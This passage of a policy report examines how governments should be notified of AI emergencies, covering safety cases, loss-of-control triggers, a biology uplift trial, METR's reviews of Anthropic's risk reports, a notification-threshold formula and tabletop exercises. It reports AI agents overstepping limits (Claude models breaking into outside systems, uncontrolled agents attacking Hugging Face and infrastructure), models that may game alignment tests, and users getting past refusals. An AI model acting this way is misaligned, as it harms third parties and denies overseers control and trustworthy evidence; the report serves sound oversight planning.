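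The agency could then co-ordinate emergency containment. It would have the power to test the system extensively, inspect some of its internal workings and read the developer's records. If the agency found a weakness that other developers might share, it could make those developers fix it too. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear plants, aviation and dangerous biological research, where the worst accidents could quickly kill thousands of people.

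A national security case could partly serve the same purpose as a reactor's emergency action levels, because a developer would have to write down beforehand which observations would prove the case wrong. The engineer on duty would only have to recognise one of these observations, without estimating how many people might die.

One objection is that developers will claim as little as possible. If a safety case doesn't mention biology, evidence that the system can help to grow a virus doesn't weaken any of its claims. Vague wording would have a similar effect, because almost no event clearly contradicts a statement that safeguards are "robust".

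The structure of the argument limits this tactic somewhat, because the developer has to support the overall conclusion that its system is safe for national security, and a case that ignored biology would not do so. But that helps only if someone can reject a weak case. Ortega does not specify which threats a case should cover. A government could settle this by publishing a minimum list of claims, each worded so that a test or an event could contradict it.

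The opposite problem is over-reporting, since "any event" that weakens a claim could include a slightly worse test score, which a council doesn't need to see. The agency could sort reports by how much of the safety argument still holds. Suppose a developer argues that its system is safe because it refuses to discuss pathogens and also because it lacks the knowledge to help. If a user gets round the refusals but receives useless answers, the second reason still supports the conclusion that the system is safe, and the report can stay with the agency. If the answers are useful, neither reason holds and the agency should notify the council.

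Ortega's regime covers only systems that a company has released to the public, although Ortega notes that developers could also write cases for internal use. This now looks like a serious gap, because the regime would have excluded the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents.

### Loss of control

RAND, an American research institute, found in 2025 that there was no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Later rules come closer to defining loss of control, but neither the federal guidance on control incidents nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act specifies how serious it must be to count as an emergency.

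The EU's Code of Practice describes loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Officials might not know that control was this hard to regain until several attempts had failed. The trigger proposed by Gomez and colleagues applies earlier, when the developer cannot confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down.

On 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unknown agent had attacked it, no developer had confirmed that it could stop that agent. An official applying this test would have notified the council that day. Four days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own and could begin to determine whether it could stop them. The test would also produce false alarms, since a developer might need an hour to check on an agent that had only lost its connection. Giving developers a short time to check before notifying the council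 would prevent many of these.

### One invented case

Suppose a developer reviewing old conversations finds that a user spent three weeks getting help to grow and alter a dangerous virus. The company's biologists think the help was substantial. The user has stopped logging in, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Neither California's incident-reporting rule nor the federal definition of a control incident would cover this case.

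Microsoft proposed in December 2026 that companies should have to report critical incidents but should be able to share near misses under protection. Aviation has a similar division between compulsory accident reports and confidential reports of pilots' mistakes. The table compares Microsoft's proposal with the other two schemes.

| Scheme | Would the developer have to report? | How soon? | What could be disputed? |
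|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | Yes, as an immediate trigger | At once | Whether "substantial" help was "expert-level" |
| Ortega | Yes, if the help weakens a claim in the national security case | Within 24 hours of discovering the incident | Whether the case made such a claim |
| Microsoft | Yes, if the event is critical | Depends on the rule adopted | Whether it is critical or a near miss |

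Each dispute gives the developer a reason to wait. The developer could argue that a model's help was not expert-level because it didn't exceed what a graduate student knows, even if it saved a beginner months of work. It could also point out that much of the information was in textbooks. SB 53 already excludes some risks when a model's output is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

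Under Microsoft's division, the most important decision would be how to classify this case. A near miss is an event whose danger has passed, so this case doesn't qualify even though nobody has been hurt, because the user may be in a laboratory at that moment. A protected channel for learning lessons would be the wrong place for it, especially if analysts removed the user's details before sharing the report. Gomez and colleagues avoid this mistake by dealing with weapons help before they ask about near misses.

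Ortega's 24-hour period starts when the developer discovers that an incident has occurred, but the developer may first spend a week deciding whether the conversations weaken a claim. The period would be more useful if it started when an employee recognised what the conversations were about.

The most urgent questions are whether the user has equipment, has ordered biological materials or is a legitimate researcher. The developer can't answer them by studying the conversations further, but the police and health agencies could begin finding out within hours. The council's staff should therefore get a call the same day, explaining what the company knows and acknowledging that there may be no danger. Neither Ortega's 24-hour notice nor Microsoft's compulsory report would guarantee that call, because the agency that received either one would still have to pass the news on.

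## Estimating harm early and choosing a threshold

If developers call the government about every user who might be growing a dangerous virus, most of the calls will probably be needless. Whether they are still worth making depends on how likely the danger is, how many people it threatens and how much an early call would help. Officials won't know any of these well on the first day, but they can still work out how likely the danger must be to justify a call. For the largest dangers, a very small probability is enough.

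### Why early estimates are poor

A developer can usually see what its model did, but not what happened next. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked "potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A developer can probably claim no more than "potential" attempts, because its records show what a user asked for but not whether the user has a laboratory.

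Even the record of what a model did can be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, so a real break-in could look like a practice one in the logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, after realising that the search had missed some transcripts.

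It is also hard to tell how far a problem has spread, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can count the users and switch the model off, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. An official who hears about one dangerous copy may have no way of knowing how many others exist. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

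Finally, there are few past cases to learn from. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. None of the four appears to have hurt anyone, but that is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had an even chance of killing someone, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that none of them did. It takes about 300 harmless cases in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per case is below 1 per cent. Even then, the estimate applies to the next case only if it resembles the earlier ones, and it may not, because new models arrive every few months.

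### A trial with novices in a laboratory

When a user has asked a model for help with a virus, officials also need to know how much the model added to what the user could already do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on this question, the largest of its kind. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little experience of laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

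The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet. Nobody received a protocol or any technical teaching, so participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

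| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The group with AI also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

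So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers had expected many more people to succeed, and so had the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed, who predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. Those forecasts were almost twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. A duty officer would have far less information than the forecasters when estimating how much a model had helped a particular stranger.

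The trial is also a poor guide to current models. It used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. In the October 2026 reply, Amodei mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI helps people with biology. He was defending Anthropic's record, and a sentence in a reply is much weaker evidence than a published trial, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would first have to obtain.

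### METR's review of a developer's own estimate

Developers also estimate risks before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary also notes that Anthropic revised its rating for some chemical and biological risks because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

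Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the misalignment rating for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

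This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not remove anything.

METR's reason for agreeing matters to a security council, because a risk that is low only while models are limited may rise with the next model. Anthropic says its own assessment has a similar limitation, since relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. An official relying on July's rating in December would need to check whether the models had since become capable enough to undermine it.

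Better access to data did not remove the uncertainty. METR had seen extensive private data by November, when it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

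Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. A council's staff who read the published version would learn METR's conclusion but not most of the facts behind it. They would need their own right to see those facts, or someone cleared to explain them.

### Deriving a threshold

An official can decide whether to call without knowing the exact probability. They only need to judge whether it is above or below a threshold, which depends on how harmful an unnecessary call would be compared with a failure to call when needed.

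Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. Let *C* be the cost of a needless notification, and *B* the amount that timely notice saves if the danger is real, after subtracting the cost of the call. Notifying then gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth doing if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a needless call to the council costs $1 million. This is far more than the cost of an hour of a few officials' time, so it also allows for disrupted work and unnecessary precautions. Suppose also that preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the US Department of Transportation's figure, and that early notice prevents 5 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise occur.

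For a threat to 50 people, early notice would save 2.5 lives on average, so *B* is $32.5 million and the threshold is 1 ÷ 33.5, or about 3 per cent. For a threat to 10,000 people, early notice would save 500 lives on average, so *B* is $6.5 billion and the threshold falls to about 0.015 per cent, or one chance in 6,500.

At such low probabilities, the formula is roughly the same as notifying the council when the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die exceeds about 1.5. A 10 per cent chance of ten thousand deaths is about 650 times that threshold, but it would not trigger notification under a rule requiring harm to be "more likely than not".

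These figures are only illustrations, and the results depend heavily on them.

| Assumption | Threshold for a threat to 50 people | Threshold for a threat to 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 per cent | 0.015 per cent |
| Early notice averts only 1 per cent of deaths | 13 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| Early notice averts 20 per cent of deaths | 0.8 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| A needless call costs $10 million | 24 per cent | 0.15 per cent |

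The share of deaths that early notice would avert is the least certain input, because no mass-casualty AI emergency has occurred from which to measure it. It also excludes ordinary accidents. Road crashes kill more than fifty Americans on a typical day, but calling the council would not save any of them, so *B* is zero and no probability is high enough to justify the call. By contrast, if an AI agent is spreading between hospitals and only the government can quickly reach all of them, early notice might avert far more than 5 per cent of the deaths.

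### The limit of attention

The formula treats each call separately, but the same few people receive all of them. Suppose agencies get 1,000 reports, of which one is dangerous. Their screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it will flag about 51 reports, of which 0.9 are dangerous and about 50 are harmless.

About 98 per cent of the screening's alarms are false, despite its apparent accuracy, because harmless reports are so much more common. In Anthropic's search of its own records, an even larger share of the initial flags were false alarms. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, and a second stage, in which Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, identified only the four incidents already known. A developer would discard nearly all such transcripts before reporting anything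 to a government, but the numbers give some idea of how much harmless material surrounds each real incident.

In the example, each alarm has about a 1.8 per cent chance of being real. That is below the 3 per cent threshold for notifying the principals of a threat to 50 people, but more than a hundred times the threshold for a threat to 10,000.

The same alarm is well worth a staff member's time, which costs much less. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written while President Biden's AI order was in force, proposed an office to sort reports of dangerous AI abilities. It budgeted $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. Using those figures instead of the $1 million lowers the threshold for a threat to 50 people to between 0.025 and 0.25 per cent. This assumes that the staff pass on the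 real dangers.

The staff should therefore have a low threshold for receiving reports, and the principals a higher one. If the staff check the 51 alarms against separate evidence, such as the victims' own records, and this second check is as accurate as the first, about 0.8 real dangers and 2.5 false alarms would remain. The principals would receive about three cases for every thousand reports, and about one in four would be real. At the highest volume in the FAS memo, the staff would get roughly one alarm a week and the principals roughly three calls a year.

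Adding the second check raises the share of real dangers missed from 10 to 19 per cent. If both rounds relied on the same logs, the second would also remove far fewer false alarms. Checking also takes time, so when a report suggests that thousands of people could die, the staff should call before they have finished checking, since even an unchecked alarm is far above the threshold.

FAS also proposed that the President and the National Security Council system should co-ordinate the response to the gravest and most urgent dangers, and gave a threat of "hundreds or thousands of fatalities" as an example. That wording gives a number of deaths but no probability. Read strictly, it could keep the council out until officials were sure the threat was real. The formula suggests notifying the council much sooner, even if another agency keeps running the response.

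### Guesses, imagined catastrophes and tired officials

Critics can fairly object that officials would be putting guesses into a formula. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

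For large threats, though, a rough guess is often good enough. If one official puts the chance at one in ten and another at one in a thousand, both should call about a threat to 10,000 people. They would disagree only about smaller threats. Uncertainty about AI's contribution also matters less when the threat is large. Suppose a user has a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous virus without AI, and the pooled range from the biology trial applies. The chance with AI would then be between 0.7 and 2.6 per cent, and any figure in that range justifies a call if thousands could die. How much the model helped matters later, when officials decide what to do about the model.

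The objection is much stronger for very unlikely catastrophes. Anyone can imagine an AI system killing a billion people, and the formula would justify a call even if the chance of that were one in 500 million. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from zero, so an official who followed the formula could end up reporting every new model.

A government could prevent this by requiring a specific observation before anyone applies the formula, such as missing model weights or an agent that its developer can't stop. It could also do the arithmetic beforehand and give duty officers a list of events that meet the threshold, much like a reactor's emergency action levels. If staff recorded how many reports of each kind turned out to involve real danger, they could correct the list every year.

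Frequent alarms change the numbers in the formula. If the principals come to ignore half of the calls they receive, *B* falls by half and the threshold for a threat to 50 people rises from about 3 to 6 per cent. Each needless call also does more harm than it first appears to, since it makes them less likely to act on the next one. The council's staff can limit this harm by sending less urgent news in writing.

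They should also state how likely they think the danger is. Principals who are told the chance is one in four are less likely to start ignoring warnings after three false alarms.

### Officials rehearse an AI emergency

RAND has tested how people might act once the principals have gathered. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, starting in spring 2025, in which participants played members of the Principals Committee and a facilitator played the National Security Adviser. Of the fifty people who took part, seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them principals, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

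At the start, participants learned that a cyber attack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. Similar attacks had hit other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown because they did not communicate.

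The response that participants preferred depended on who they thought was to blame.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Co-operate quickly with China to lock down networks |

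The first and third of these responses are nearly impossible to combine, so participants in every exercise wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and would have needed help from the companies that make and run them. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive or disruptive action.

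Twenty-six deaths would meet the fifty-casualty threshold in American AI laws only if at least 25 more people were seriously hurt. A council that waited for casualties to reach that threshold might have missed the first meeting, where participants were already discussing war with China.

The exercises are limited evidence of what a committee would decide, and better evidence of what it would want to know. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts, people may take greater risks in a game than in office, and the researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs.

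Others have run similar exercises since. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus led to a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS, a Washington think tank, held for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes Peter Huang, a participant in another exercise, as saying afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

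RAND's four exercises began with the committee already in session, so they did not test whether anyone would have convened it. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills of the government's response to AI emergencies. One such drill could start before the committee meets, by giving a duty officer an ambiguous report from a developer among fifty harmless ones and timing how long the ambiguous one takes to reach the adviser.

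The exercises also support a common worry that early notice can turn a technical question into a political one. If ministers or principals meet before engineers have any evidence, they may settle on the attacker who best fits their existing concerns. Analysts may then find it awkward to report that the culprit was a faulty AI agent from an American company. Governments sometimes name culprits early, as when Scott Bessent blamed a Chinese model for the attacks on French supermarkets without offering public evidence.

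Waiting for certainty is a poor solution because the steps that participants considered useful against any attacker work best when taken early. The first notice could list what has happened, which systems are exposed and what is still unknown, without identifying the attacker. The technical agency's estimate should reach the council in the agency's own words, along with the date and the agency's reasoning. If the estimate later changed, the principals could see whether new evidence was the reason.
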